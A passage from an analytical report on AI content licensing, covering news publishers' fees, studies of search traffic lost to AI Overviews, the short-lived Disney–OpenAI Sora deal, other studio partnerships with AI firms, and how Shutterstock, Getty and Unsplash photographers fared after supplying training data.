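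Comparing licence fees with revenue understates their value, however, because the articles already exist and a licence costs almost nothing to fulfil. Most of the fee therefore becomes profit, after legal costs and any share for journalists. News Corp's earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation were about $1.4 billion in the same year, and $100 million would be about 7% of that. Amazon's fee equals around 5% of the *Times*'s adjusted operating profit.

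People Inc. depends more on licensing, but its accounts don't report AI income separately. According to Davies, the company reported $52.7 million of "licensing and other" revenue for the third quarter of 2026 and named Meta and Apple News as significant contributors. Its total revenue was about $430 million in the same quarter of 2025, so "licensing and other" is probably about an eighth of the total. The AI part could be much smaller, because Apple News is an app that sends readers to articles, not an AI developer.

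### How many visits do AI summaries cost?

Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers that usually appear above the ordinary search results, are the best-studied cause of lost visits. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 Americans in January 2026 to install a browser extension for two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension removed the overview and moved the other results up. The rest saw Google as usual. Over 95% of both groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

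On searches that triggered an overview, people who saw it clicked on ordinary results 0.38 times per search, compared with 0.61 times for people whose overview the extension had removed, so the overview cut clicks by 38%. The two groups behaved alike on searches that triggered no overview, as expected if the overview caused the difference. Agarwal and Sen put the reduction at 39.8% in a later article, and *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026) cites another randomised experiment that also found about 40%.

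The loss across all searches is smaller, because only 42% of searches in the experiment triggered an overview. Combining the figures gives about 0.53 clicks per search with overviews and 0.62 without, a loss of roughly 15%. The loss will grow if Google shows overviews more often. AdExchanger's *The AI Search Reckoning Is Dismantling Open Web Traffic* reports that overviews appeared on 35% of the search keywords associated with People Inc.'s content in one quarter and 55% in the next.

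Random assignment makes this the best evidence on cause, but the experiment covers only desktop users of one browser and counts clicks to all kinds of websites, not just news sites. News publishers may lose less on their newest stories. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) notes that Google turns overviews off for some news searches, particularly on breaking stories. This does not protect publishers of health advice or recipes.

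An earlier study of browsing records, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), found that users clicked a result on 8% of pages with an overview and 15% of pages without one. The study says it can't show cause, because Google may display overviews on searches that would have led to few clicks anyway. This difference between searches mattered little in Agarwal and Sen's experiment. When the extension hid the overview, people clicked almost as often (0.61) as on searches that never triggered one (0.63).

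Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, studied the real launch of Google's AI overviews, which became standard in the United States in May 2024 but not yet in Germany or France. They compared search visits to about half a million English Wikipedia articles with visits to their German versions, and did the same with French. English traffic fell by about 5% relative to both, or around 100 million visits a month.

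This design covers a whole year's traffic to a real publisher, but it assumes that traffic to the English and European editions would otherwise have changed at the same rate. Faster growth of ChatGPT among English speakers, for example, would have looked like an effect of the overviews. The 5% average also includes many readers who saw no overviews, since only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. The effect must have been larger among people who did see them.

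Industry figures show how much traffic publishers have lost, though not why. *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (Axios, 2026) reports that page views from Google Search fell 34% between December 2024 and December 2025, based on data from the analytics company Chartbeat. Total page views fell only 6%, which Axios considers normal for a year without a big election, partly because more readers arrived directly or through emails and apps. A publisher that loses a third of its search traffic can therefore lose less than a third of its business, especially if it sells subscriptions.

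### The click-through advantage

Executives who signed in 2024 also hoped that chatbots would send readers back to them, and for a while this seemed to be happening. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI bots for access, measures how often people click through from an AI answer to a site. For sites with licensing deals, the rate fell from 8.8% in the first quarter of 2025 to 1.33% in the fourth, as Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* reports. For sites without deals, it fell from 0.8% to 0.27% (TollBit, 2026), between the second and fourth quarters according to Digiday.

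Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) concludes that the "deal premium" had essentially evaporated. Licensed sites' lead in visits did nearly disappear, falling from about 80 more visitors per thousand answers than unlicensed sites to about 11 more by the end of the year. But licensed sites still had about five times the click-through rate of the others. Some of that gap may not be due to licences, since publishers with deals tend to be famous ones whose links people would click anyway.

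Even at the higher rate, AI applications send publishers very few readers. They supply 0.12% of publishers' referral traffic in TollBit's data, against about 80% from Google. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) found referrals to other sites in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. People may overestimate how often they click. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news and 4% of all respondents said they always or often clicked through to the source, which would be nearly half of those who used chatbots for news.

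Google disputes the pessimistic interpretation for its own products. In December 2026 it began showing site owners their clicks from AI features, and said that half of the sites that appeared in those features daily had a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall. Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found*, checked a set of websites and found that most did not have a higher rate in AI features, though he doesn't consider them a fair sample. He also notes that the data can't show how many visits the AI answers displaced.

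Clicks fell for publishers with and without licences, so signing probably didn't cause most of the fall. For a deal to pay, the fee has to cover only the extra loss that signing causes, which nobody has measured. If that loss is small, even a modest fee leaves a publisher better off than not signing, although publishers as a group may be losing far more than they receive.

### The double bind

In her Brookings article, Courtney Radsch calls the result a "double bind". Falling traffic pushes publishers towards licence income, which increasingly comes through the companies whose products reduced the traffic. Google and Microsoft both pay publishers for content and run search engines that answer questions directly.

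Google is the clearest case of an AI company that may displace the publishers supplying it. Until 2026, a publisher could keep its articles out of AI Overviews only by leaving Google Search or by stripping the text from its search listings. In a 2019 Google experiment, similarly stripped listings cut traffic to news publishers by 45%. DMG Media, which publishes the *Daily Mail*, told the UK's competition regulator that leaving was "not commercially viable". Google could use the articles in its answers without paying, but OpenAI had to pay because it could send publishers few visitors.

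The regulator ordered an opt-out from AI Overviews in June 2026, and on August 31 Google gave every site a setting that removes it from them with no stated effect on its search ranking. Almost no sites left. Liu looked at nearly 15,000 sites that already blocked AI crawlers, the ones with the most reason to leave, and found that overviews still cited more than 99.5% of them a week after the setting appeared. There was no sign of departures by mid-November either. Liu can't see the setting and has to infer departures from missing citations, and eleven weeks is a short time, but a mass withdrawal would have been visible.

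Each site has good reason to stay in Google's AI overviews. If one newspaper leaves, Google writes the overview from its competitors' articles, readers still have no need to click, and the newspaper also loses its citation. The chemical companies that licensed their processes because a rival would do it anyway were in much the same position. But a publisher that stays without being paid has a weak case for a fee, which is one reason publishers have become interested in bargaining together.

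Radsch's account fits some of the largest payers less well. Meta and Amazon don't run the search engines that publishers relied on, and their fees give publishers some income that doesn't depend on Google. OpenAI falls in between, because people make fewer conventional searches once they start using ChatGPT. But Meta has let agreements with publishers lapse before. In 2021 the company, then called Facebook, pledged $1 billion to journalism over three years. It also paid some publishers millions of dollars for its News tab, but in 2022 it decided not to renew those agreements.

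Publishers have options besides signing. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, found that large publishers have been moving towards richer content that language models can't easily replicate. The largest groups also get most of the direct deals, while smaller publishers rely on marketplaces that charge bots by the page, according to Rijo (2026) in *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page*.

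Yet small publishers have lost the largest share of their search traffic. Over two years, search referrals fell 60% at the small sites Chartbeat tracks and 22% at the large ones. TollBit counted one AI bot visit for every 31 human visits at the end of 2025. At that ratio, a site with 10,000 human page views a day might get about 320 bot visits. If every bot paid the lowest price of $0.001 per visit, the site would earn roughly $120 a year.

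## Why are film studios working with AI video companies?

Film studios started licensing to AI developers later than newspapers did. In May 2024, the week News Corp signed with OpenAI, Bloomberg reported that Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, were offering Hollywood studios tens of millions of dollars for material to improve their AI video models. Engadget's *Meta and Google want to make AI deals with Hollywood studios* reports that Disney and Netflix would not license their films and series but were interested in other ways of working together. Warner Bros. Discovery was willing to license some programmes, but only from certain divisions, according to The Star's *Alphabet, Meta offer millions to partner with Hollywood on AI* (2024). In December 2025, Disney became the first major studio to let an AI video tool use its best-known characters.

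Performers' rights make a film harder to license than a newspaper article. A film contains actors' faces and voices, and a studio that owns the film may still need the actors' consent before an AI company can imitate them. Performers may also object publicly. In the week of the Bloomberg report, Scarlett Johansson, who had refused to work with OpenAI, demanded that it stop using a chatbot voice that sounded like hers.

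Studios also had no earlier film deal to compare offers with, and opinions of what their libraries were worth varied widely. LAist's *Should Hollywood studios license their content to train AI models?*, which summarises an article in the trade newsletter The Ankler, gives a forecast that AI companies would spend $10 billion on media and entertainment licences in a single year, about fifteen times the total of the public prices that Jia and colleagues found. But Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had suggested that individual titles are overvalued and that Meta would soon need little more training data, though as a prospective buyer he had reason to talk the price down.

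Studios also feared that a model trained on their films would learn to replace them. The Ankler argued that they should license anyway, because technology companies had profited from streaming when studios moved too slowly. But a studio lost little by waiting in 2024, because AI tools could make only short clips, which people didn't watch instead of films. Newspapers, by contrast, could already lose readers to chatbot summaries.

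### What Disney agreed to sell

In September 2025 OpenAI launched an app for making and sharing short AI videos, named Sora after its video model. OpenAI had reportedly told studios and talent agencies that their work could appear in the app unless they opted out, according to Engadget's *Disney's deal with OpenAI is about controlling the future of copyright*. Disney and other major studios refused to take part, according to aggregoctt's *Disney invests $1 billion in OpenAI, licenses 200 characters*, and OpenAI later retreated from the policy.

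OpenAI and Disney announced a three-year agreement on December 11 (OpenAI, 2025). It would let people use Sora to make short videos, and ChatGPT to make still images, featuring any of more than 200 characters from Disney, Pixar, Marvel and Star Wars, along with their costumes, props, vehicles and settings. Disney+ would show a selection of the videos. Disney would also invest $1 billion in OpenAI, build products with its models and give ChatGPT to employees. Only the first year was exclusive, according to Storyboard18's *Disney–OpenAI partnership grants one year of exclusivity before opening doors to rivals* (2025), so Disney could later license the same characters to other AI developers.

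OpenAI was to give Disney warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reports that the deal involved only warrants and no cash licence fee, but *Disney Teams Up With OpenAI*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes payment for uses of the characters at an undisclosed rate. VitalLaw (2026) notes that the companies did not disclose the full terms. If Bloomberg is right, the licence would have earned Disney nothing unless OpenAI's shares were worth more than the fixed price, and it would have given other studios no price to cite in their own talks.

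The licence avoided the problem of performers' rights by excluding actors' likenesses and voices. Axios' *Disney comes to Sora* (2025) describes the 200 characters it covered as "animated, masked and creature characters". Users could generate Marvel and Star Wars characters whom actors play on screen, such as Captain America and Han Solo, but only in animated or illustrated versions. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, still said it would monitor the deal closely.

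Disney also got a say in what users made. According to Axios, a long appendix to the agreement listed situations Disney didn't want its characters associated with. A joint steering committee would monitor users' creations for violations of those rules. OpenAI separately promised age-appropriate policies and controls against illegal or harmful content.

The announcement does not mention training. Piracy Monitor's *Disney invests $1B in OpenAI, licenses 200 copyrighted characters* quotes Variety's report that the agreement did not let OpenAI train its models on Disney's material. But DeepLearning.AI's article says the agreement "lets OpenAI train" Sora to depict the characters. Variety's report is probably more accurate, because it addresses the question directly and DeepLearning.AI may be using "train" loosely.

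A training ban may have made little difference to what Sora could draw. OpenAI had asked studios to opt out, which strongly suggests that the model could already produce their characters, so the licence may mostly have let OpenAI remove a filter. The copyright scholar Sag told Fortune (2025) that deals like this one make a model's outputs legal whether or not its training was fair use. He also saw the deal as a hedge against Hollywood's lawsuits.

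Disney was selling permission more than data, which put it in a stronger position than a newspaper, because a chatbot can report the news without the *Wall Street Journal* but only Disney can license Elsa from *Frozen*. *Bob Iger says Disney’s $1 billion deal with OpenAI is an ‘opportunity’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that Iger, then Disney's chief executive, said the growth of AI video was "going to happen regardless" and that Disney would rather take part than be disrupted by it. But his point applies to AI video in general, not to AI videos of Disney's characters.

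Engadget explains the control terms differently, arguing that Disney chose the one AI company over which it had leverage. OpenAI was unprofitable, faced strong competitors and had signed more than $1.4 trillion of infrastructure deals. Google's parent, Alphabet, was worth over $3 trillion and needed Disney's approval far less. The day before Disney announced the OpenAI deal, it sent Google a letter demanding that it stop using Disney's works. The two explanations are compatible. OpenAI's weakness could explain why Disney negotiated with it first, and Disney's ownership of the characters could explain why it had something to bargain with.

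The deal also put few of Disney's own sales at risk. A clip of a few seconds doesn't replace a film, and Iger expected the selection of clips on Disney+ to bring in younger viewers.

### Sora closes

Disney and OpenAI announced their agreement while it still needed definitive contracts and board approval. They expected Sora to start producing Disney's characters in early 2026. On the evening of Monday, March 23, teams from both companies met to work on a Sora project. Thirty minutes after the meeting, Disney's team learned that OpenAI was dropping Sora altogether, according to *OpenAI drops AI video tool Sora, startling Disney*, a Reuters report in BusinessWorld. OpenAI announced the closure the next day. The $1 billion deal had never closed, and no money had changed hands.

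OpenAI shut down Sora because it was preparing for a possible stock market listing, wanted to concentrate on coding tools and corporate customers, and needed Sora's computing power for other teams. These reasons had little to do with Disney. Semafor's *OpenAI shuts down Sora gaming app* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the videos cost OpenAI $15 million a day. At that rate, Disney's entire investment would have paid for about 67 days.

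Disney's contract terms covered what users could do with its characters inside Sora, but not how long OpenAI would run Sora. An output licence has little value once the product closes, whereas a publisher that sells a training licence for a fixed fee is paid whatever the developer later does with the model. Disney had not yet received any of the shares and warrants from its investment in OpenAI. These might have given it some protection, because they were in the company as a whole, and closing an expensive product could have made the rest of the company more valuable.

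As with Sora, Disney's plans with Epic Games depended on a product that another company managed, and owning a large stake in Epic did not protect Disney. In 2024 it agreed to invest $1.5 billion in Epic, the maker of *Fortnite*, to build a digital world for its characters. Josh D'Amaro, who became Disney's chief executive in March 2026, joined Epic's board as an observer. On the day OpenAI announced Sora's closure, Epic said it would lay off 1,000 people because players were spending less time in *Fortnite*. *Disney CEO's no good, very bad week* (Bove, 2026) recounts both announcements and leaves open whether the digital world will go ahead.

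A supplier can ask for terms that reduce this risk, such as a minimum payment, a long notice period or the right to move finished work to another developer. The public terms of the OpenAI deal included none of these. Disney lost little, since it had paid nothing and still owned its characters. WDWinfo's *OpenAI Shuts Down Sora, Ending Disney’s $1B Deal* reproduces a statement in which Disney said that it respected OpenAI's decision and would keep working with AI platforms.

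In August, Disney and TikTok announced another way for fans to use Disney's characters. Their agreement lets TikTok's creators use material from hundreds of films and other titles from Pixar, Marvel, Star Wars and the television network FX, according to Bi (2026), in *Sora关门、TikTok开门，迪士尼IP授权“换轨”*. The agreement makes sense if Disney mainly wanted fans to spend more time with its stories, since that doesn't require an AI model.

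### Models for one studio

Disney took a different approach to AI in its own production work. In November 2026, Adobe, which makes Photoshop and the Firefly image and video models, announced a multi-year alliance with Disney (Adobe, 2026). Through its Firefly Foundry service, Adobe customises models using Disney's own characters, environments and visual styles. *Disney, Adobe Launch Strategic Partnership to Advance AI-Powered Storytelling* (Manfredi, 2026) describes these models as proprietary. Disney's employees use them, not the public.

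The team that designs Disney's theme parks is experimenting with a model that turns a rough hand drawing into finished concept art. Disney's film studios will start with custom models for post-production and visual effects, and its sports network ESPN will look for ways to use AI in highlights, documentaries and its archive.

This kind of model avoids much of the competition that worried studios in 2024. Sora would have let anyone make a Disney scene, and a general model trained on Disney's films might help other studios make similar films. If Adobe keeps the customised models separate, neither happens, and Disney gets cheaper or faster production from its own archive. Disney's artists may still lose work, since a model that turns a sketch into concept art does part of a concept artist's job.

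Disney depends on Adobe too, but with less risk, because Adobe's main business is creative software and it has more reason to keep Firefly running than OpenAI had to keep Sora. Disney could still lose a customised model if the alliance ended, since the model might be useless without Adobe's underlying technology. The alliance also gives Adobe publicity through marketing campaigns and events with Disney's parks, cruise line and studios.

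Lionsgate, the studio behind the *John Wick* films, made a deal in 2024 with Runway, the AI video company that also works with Getty. Runway agreed to build a custom model from Lionsgate's film and television library, but later reports suggested that the library was too small.

Those reports are plausible because Lionsgate's library is small compared with YouTube. Lionsgate owns roughly 20,000 titles. If the average title runs for ninety minutes, the library holds about 30,000 hours of video. YouTube's users have been uploading more than 500 hours a minute, so they add that much in about an hour. A general video model needs an enormous variety of footage to learn how people walk, how water moves and how light changes across a room.

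Fine-tuning an existing general model takes much less data than training one from scratch, because the studio's material only has to teach it how a particular character or set should look. Adobe describes what it does with Disney's work as "customized", which suggests fine-tuning. A library too small to train a video model can therefore still be useful for adapting one.

Sag doubts that licensing could ever supply enough data for a leading language model, but he told Fortune that a developer with the right partners could train an image or video model entirely on licensed data. Lionsgate's experience suggests that those partners would have to include more than one film studio, and probably owners of large collections of ordinary footage.

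### Lionsgate becomes an investor in AI

Lionsgate and Runway expanded their partnership in June 2026, when Lionsgate took an equity stake in Runway and the two companies started a programme to develop new films and series together. Chitwood (2026), in *Lionsgate Takes Equity Stake in Runway, Will Mine IP for AI-Generated Shorts*, reports that their first releases will be short AI-generated series based on Lionsgate franchises, though the companies did not say which ones.

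The new arrangement requires less of Lionsgate's library. A series about a familiar character needs an audience that knows the character and a licence to use him, and Lionsgate can supply both even if it doesn't have enough footage to train a model. The arrangement also makes Lionsgate a producer of AI video, so the studio can earn some of the money from the shorts even if they take viewers from its older work.

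Some investors thought Lionsgate was still in trouble. In July, Anson Funds, an investment firm that buys shares and presses companies to change, sent the studio's board a letter urging it to redefine the company for the AI era or put it up for sale. The news site Semafor reviewed the letter. *Lionsgate pushed to sell as market prices it as an AI loser* (Dina, 2026) quotes Anson's Sagar Gupta on how the market sorts companies "bluntly into 'AI winners' and 'AI losers'". Gupta argued that Lionsgate's shares had fallen sharply when new AI video models, such as Sora and ByteDance's Seedance, came out.

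Gupta's claim is hard to judge without share-price data, because Lionsgate's shares move for many reasons and Anson would profit from a sale at a high price. Gupta thinks that the market is wrong, that the library could earn licensing revenue and make Lionsgate worth more to a buyer, and that the company has failed to explain this to investors.

Disney's deal with OpenAI ended in March, before Anson wrote its letter, and OpenAI paid nothing under it. Dina still treats the deal as current proof that AI video companies will pay to use studio characters. The evidence that licensing could bring in a large income was therefore weaker in August than it had seemed in December. Lionsgate's 20,000 titles could still be valuable to a licensee, mostly for their franchises and clear rights, because they contain few hours of footage by the standards of video training.

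### Google buys into one studio and approaches others

Also in June 2026, Google invested $75 million in A24, the independent studio that released *Moonlight* and *Everything Everywhere All at Once*. Knapp's *Google Invests $75 Million in A24 for New AI Partnership* (2026) reports that this was Google's first stake in a film studio. The deal gives Google no access to A24's library or data, according to mxdwn Movies' *Google and A24 Form $75 Million Partnership to Develop AI Filmmaking Tools* (2026). It lets A24's engineers and filmmakers work with research from Google DeepMind on tools such as AI-assisted storyboarding.

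A24 is supplying its filmmakers' knowledge of what a useful tool would do. Google can learn from them which parts of their work directors would hand to a model, which it couldn't learn from a film library. A24 also avoids a fight with its directors and audience by leaving out its library. Kane Parsons, who directed the studio's recent hit *Backrooms*, has spoken out strongly against generative tools, and mxdwn Movies notes that A24's audience is mostly under 35, an age group that is wary of AI.

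Netflix, which would not license its programmes in 2024, has gone further and bought InterPositive, a start-up that makes AI tools for filmmakers. Owning the company removes the risk that a partner will shut down the tool, but few other studios could afford to buy and run an AI company.

Google has also shown interest in training on studios' content, which it agreed not to do in its deal with A24. MediaPost reported in 2026 that the company had held introductory meetings with major Hollywood studios about using their characters, storylines and other content to train its AI models. The report suggests that deals could be worth millions of dollars per character, or perhaps billions in all, but these figures are guesses, since no deals had been signed. They are far above the tens of millions that Bloomberg reported in 2024.

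Google needs ordinary footage less than smaller developers do because it owns YouTube. Studios can offer it consistent, professionally lit film with clear ownership and, most importantly, permission to show their characters. A studio's bargaining position depends on which of these Google wants. Google can get well-made footage from any of several studios, so one that refuses gives up the fee without keeping a competitor out. But for *Star Wars*, Google has to deal with Disney. Studios could therefore do better by pricing characters separately from footage, or by licensing characters for use in generated videos while keeping their libraries out of training, as Disney reportedly did with OpenAI.

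### Who holds the data, the model and the shares

| Arrangement | What the studio supplies | Who runs the model | Who owns shares in whom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disney and OpenAI, ended March 2026 | Permission to show over 200 characters | OpenAI | Disney was to own part of OpenAI, but the deal never closed |
| Disney and Adobe | Artwork and character details for Disney's own models | Adobe, for Disney's use | No stake reported |
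| Lionsgate and Runway | Library for a custom model (2024), franchises for AI series (2026) | Runway | Lionsgate owns part of Runway |
| A24 and Google | Filmmakers' expertise, no library or data | Google, with tools developed jointly | Google owns part of A24 |
| Google's talks with major studios | Films, characters and storylines for training | Google | No stake reported |

The table's last two columns matter most if AI video becomes good enough to compete with films. Shares in an AI developer can insure a studio against displacement, but only if the stake is large enough to cover the loss. Disney was worth roughly $200 billion when it announced the OpenAI deal. If AI video took away a tenth of that, or $20 billion, Disney's $1 billion of OpenAI shares would have to become worth $21 billion to make up the loss. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion in late 2025, so its value would have to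 rise above $10 trillion. The warrants would have helped, but nobody has published how many there were.

A stake in Runway might protect a company as small as Lionsgate better, but only if Runway is the AI company that succeeds. The models that Gupta blamed for the falls in Lionsgate's share price came from OpenAI and ByteDance. A strong new model from either would also hurt Runway, so Lionsgate could lose money on both its films and its Runway shares.

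In Google's deal with A24, the AI company invested in the studio. A24 has $75 million to spend now but gets no share of Google's profits if the tools succeed. At A24's 2024 valuation of about $3.5 billion, $75 million buys around 2% of the company. If AI video halved A24's value, Google would lose less than $40 million, which is too little to change what a company of its size does with its video models.

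## What happened to firms in other fields that supplied data early?

Shutterstock began selling pictures for AI training in July 2021, two years before AP signed with OpenAI. As a listed company, it reports its sales every quarter, with data licences listed separately from its older business. Its accounts therefore give an unusually long record of what an early supplier earned and what happened to its other sales.

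### Shutterstock's two businesses

Shutterstock is mainly a marketplace. Photographers, illustrators and musicians upload work, advertisers and publishers pay to use it, and Shutterstock passes on a royalty. It also sells AI developers large datasets on themes such as food or vehicles, with keywords and a description for each item. The descriptions matter because an image generator learns by matching pictures to words. Shutterstock (2024) tells contributors that buyers may use the datasets only to train models.

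Shutterstock announced its partnership with OpenAI in October 2022. Early in 2023 it added an image generator based on OpenAI's DALL-E to its site, and that July the two companies signed a six-year agreement for training data, according to a Shutterstock release. Data sales more than quintupled to $104 million in 2023, managers said on the *SSTK Q4 2023 Earnings Call*. "Anchor customers" were worth about $10 million a year each, according to a Bloomberg interview reposted by EMEA Tribune. Reuters had named Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Apple among the buyers. Shutterstock's chief executive expected $250 million a year from AI licensing by 2027, according to Sherwood News' *AI deals to make up a third of Shutterstock’s current revenue*.

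The table gives revenue in millions of dollars. The figures for 2022 to 2024 come from Shutterstock's *Form 10-K*, its annual report to the US securities regulator, and those for 2025 come from Shutterstock (2026). The last row comes from secwatch.observer's *Shutterstock Q3 revenue falls 33% to $173.9M* (2026), an automated summary of a company filing. The percentages in that summary also give the approximate split for the same quarter of 2025.

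| Period | Content | Data, distribution and services | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 789 | 39 | 828 |
| 2023 | 737 | 137 | 875 |
| 2024 | 760 | 175 | 935 |
| 2025 | 787 | 203 | 990 |
| July–September 2025 | about 195 | about 66 | 260 |
| July–September 2026 | 158 | 16 | 174 |

AI data made up about three quarters of the "data" column in 2023. The column also includes income from Giphy, a library of animated images that Shutterstock bought that year, and from a studio that makes pictures to order.

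Selling data looked like a very good decision that year, when Shutterstock's content revenue fell by $52 million but its data segment grew by $99 million. Content revenue rose in 2024 and 2025, largely because Shutterstock bought Envato, a marketplace for design templates, for about $250 million in July 2024. Shutterstock attributes the 2025 increase to Envato and reports continued weakness in the rest of its content business.

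In the third quarter of 2026, Shutterstock's data segment brought in about $50 million less than a year earlier, and its content segment about $37 million less. Most of the fall therefore came from the data business, which was meant to make up for the decline in content. Total revenue over the twelve months to September 2026 was about $815 million, less than in 2022, before Shutterstock owned Giphy or Envato.

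A single quarter's revenue can mislead, because Shutterstock records data revenue when it delivers the files. The segment that includes data licensing, Giphy and the studio brought in $56 million in the second quarter of 2026 and $16 million in the third. Each customer is worth about $10 million a year, so a few late deliveries could account for much of the drop. But the segment's revenue had also fallen year over year, by 19% in the last quarter of 2025 and by 16% in the second quarter of 2026. Even in its best year, the whole segment brought in less than the $250 million that the chief executive expected from AI licensing alone.

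The filings don't explain why AI developers are buying less. One plausible reason, which Marconi gave to news publishers, is that developers have already trained on the archive. Shutterstock announced in February that it would spend more on creating and labelling new data for customers, which suggests that the existing archive no longer sells as well.

### Did AI take the customers?

Shutterstock had 890,000 subscribers in September 2026, down from 1,060,000 a year earlier, and paid downloads fell by 19%. The company blames a shortage of new customers, which would be expected if people now generate the pictures they need for websites.

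But Shutterstock also changed in ways unrelated to AI. It finds new customers mainly through marketing, and it spent 16% less on sales and marketing in the second quarter than a year earlier (Shutterstock, 2026). It also paid $35 million to settle a US government investigation into how it signed up subscribers and let them cancel. If cancelling has become easier, some subscribers may have left for that reason. Shutterstock also spent eighteen months on a merger with its rival Getty Images that did not go through.

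The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined AI's effect on stock images when it investigated that merger. The CMA's *Getty abandons Shutterstock merger plans* (2026) explains that it dropped its concerns about competition in stock content partly because it expects large AI companies to compete increasingly with both firms. It also expects more competition from Adobe and Canva, which sell design software with pictures included. Getty and Shutterstock had an interest in emphasising AI competition because it helped their case for merging, but the CMA also surveyed customers and gathered evidence for months.

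The CMA cleared the merger on condition that Shutterstock sell its editorial business, which supplies news, sport and celebrity pictures. That business brought in $32.7 million in 2025, about 3% of Shutterstock's revenue (Shutterstock, 2026). The two companies had earlier offered to sell it, but Getty's board decided against the sale and ended the merger on July 7 (Getty Images, 2026). The CMA called this "ultimately a commercial choice". Getty may have lost interest in a company whose sales were falling.

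Shutterstock then wrote down its goodwill, the amount it had paid for other companies beyond the value of their identifiable assets, by $174 million in one quarter and $203 million in the next. The two write-downs removed about two thirds of the goodwill it had at the start of the year. Neither used any cash, and the company linked the first partly to the failed merger.

### Getty's own generator

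Getty was more guarded with its archive. It sued Stability AI, which makes image generators, and built its own generator with Nvidia, trained on pictures that Getty had the rights to use. It has since included its AI tools in subscriptions to iStock, its cheaper image service, according to a summary of its earnings call (Getty Images, 2025). This bundling makes it hard to know whether the generator is profitable. Some subscribers may stay for the generator, while others may download fewer photographs.

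Getty's main business has done better than Shutterstock's, though parts of it have weakened. Getty Images (2026) reported revenue of $981 million for 2025, up 4.5% and a company record. In the second quarter of 2026, revenue from annual subscriptions grew by 7.1%, but the number of active annual subscribers fell by a quarter, from 321,000 to 240,000. Subscription Insider's *Getty Images Subscription Revenue Rises as Subscribers Fall* (2026) notes that Getty had deliberately pulled back from part of the business. In results from Getty Images (2026), chief executive Craig Peters described "continued pressure" on iStock and on sales to agencies, alongside growth among large corporate customers. According to a summary of the earnings call by Webull (2026), managers blamed the weakness on long-term changes in the market and on AI's effect on search traffic. The news and sport picture business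 grew, helped by major world events.

Both companies are losing customers for ordinary stock pictures, and Getty is growing in pictures that a generator can't supply, such as real photographs of last night's match. This suggests that a picture firm's losses depend more on the kind of pictures it sells than on whether it sold them for training. Refusing to sell wouldn't have kept generators off the market, since Stability AI's early models were trained on billions of images collected from the open web. Getty isn't a clean comparison, however, because it has licensed content to AI companies too. In late 2025, Getty Images (2025) announced partnerships to put its pictures into AI platforms.

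### What the photographers got

Through its Contributor Fund, Shutterstock pays contributors an average of 20% of what buyers pay for datasets. Each contributor's share depends on how much of their work the datasets contain. Since January 2023 contributors have been able to opt out, but only from future datasets. Shutterstock had already been selling datasets for a year and a half by then, relying on a clause in its terms of service that let it develop new products. Contributors can't see which datasets include their pictures.

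In 2023 Kneschke, a Shutterstock contributor, surveyed other contributors about what they had received. PetaPixel's *Shutterstock May Have Paid Out Over $4 Million* (2023) reports an average of $0.0078 per picture and a median of $0.0069. The median respondent had 2,112 pictures, which would earn about $15 at the median rate. The respondents weren't a random sample, but none received as much as four cents a picture.

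Payments probably grew afterwards. If the fund had paid out $4 million at $0.0078 a picture, it covered about 500 million pictures. Twenty per cent of the $104 million in data sales for 2023 would be about $21 million, or roughly four cents a picture for the year, which would give the median respondent about $85. These sums are too small to keep a photographer in business without ordinary sales. In the model by Luo and colleagues, AI income was large enough to do so, and paying it let the marketplace price human pictures out of the market.

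Training datasets created demand for some pictures that nobody would otherwise buy. Since June 2023, Shutterstock has accepted pictures for training that its marketplace rejects, so photographers can earn a little from them.

### How photographers reacted at Unsplash

A marketplace for pictures depends on people continuing to upload. In *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data*, Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues (2024) studied what happened to uploads when Unsplash released its contributors' work for AI training. Unsplash is a site with about 6 million pictures that anyone may use for free, even commercially.

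In August 2020, Unsplash published a dataset of 25,000 nature photographs for commercial use, including AI training. It contained descriptive data and links that anyone could use to download the photographs. Unsplash also shared data on its whole library, but only for non-commercial research and by application. The photographers weren't paid and could opt out only by deleting their pictures or accounts.

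Unsplash chose the photographs with a database query for up to 25,000 pictures that software had tagged as "nature" and an editor had featured. The query specified no order, so the database returned whichever matching pictures it reached first. Peukert and colleagues found that neither a picture's age or popularity nor its photographer's predicted its place in the list. The software's confidence in the "nature" tag had a small effect.

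They therefore compared 8,298 photographers who had at least one picture in the dataset with 3,754 whose pictures met the same criteria but fell beyond the cut-off. They measured how each group's monthly uploads changed after the dataset appeared, and attributed the difference between the two changes to the release.

Before the release, the photographers in the dataset uploaded an average of 2.9 pictures a month. Afterwards, they uploaded 1.11 fewer a month than expected from the comparison group's trend, a fall of 38%. The share who uploaded anything in a given month fell by about 7 percentage points, from 26%. The drop was immediate and deepened after two years, when image generators became well known.

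Photographers who advertised themselves as available for hire cut their uploads by about 1.6 pictures a month, compared with 0.7 for the others. Few closed their accounts. In May 2023, 96.2% of photographers outside the dataset still had an account, and the share for those in it was less than one percentage point lower. The 1,084 photographers whose Instagram activity Peukert and colleagues could follow kept posting there as before, so they seem to have gone on taking pictures but given fewer of them to Unsplash.

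Photographers in the dataset had been uploading about three pictures a month, and the others about one. The query picked photographs more or less at random, so photographers with more eligible pictures were more likely to be included. If prolific photographers tend to slow down after a few busy years, some of the 38% would have happened anyway. However, the gap between the groups was stable for eighteen months before the release and widened immediately after it. Comparisons with two broader groups of photographers gave larger estimates.

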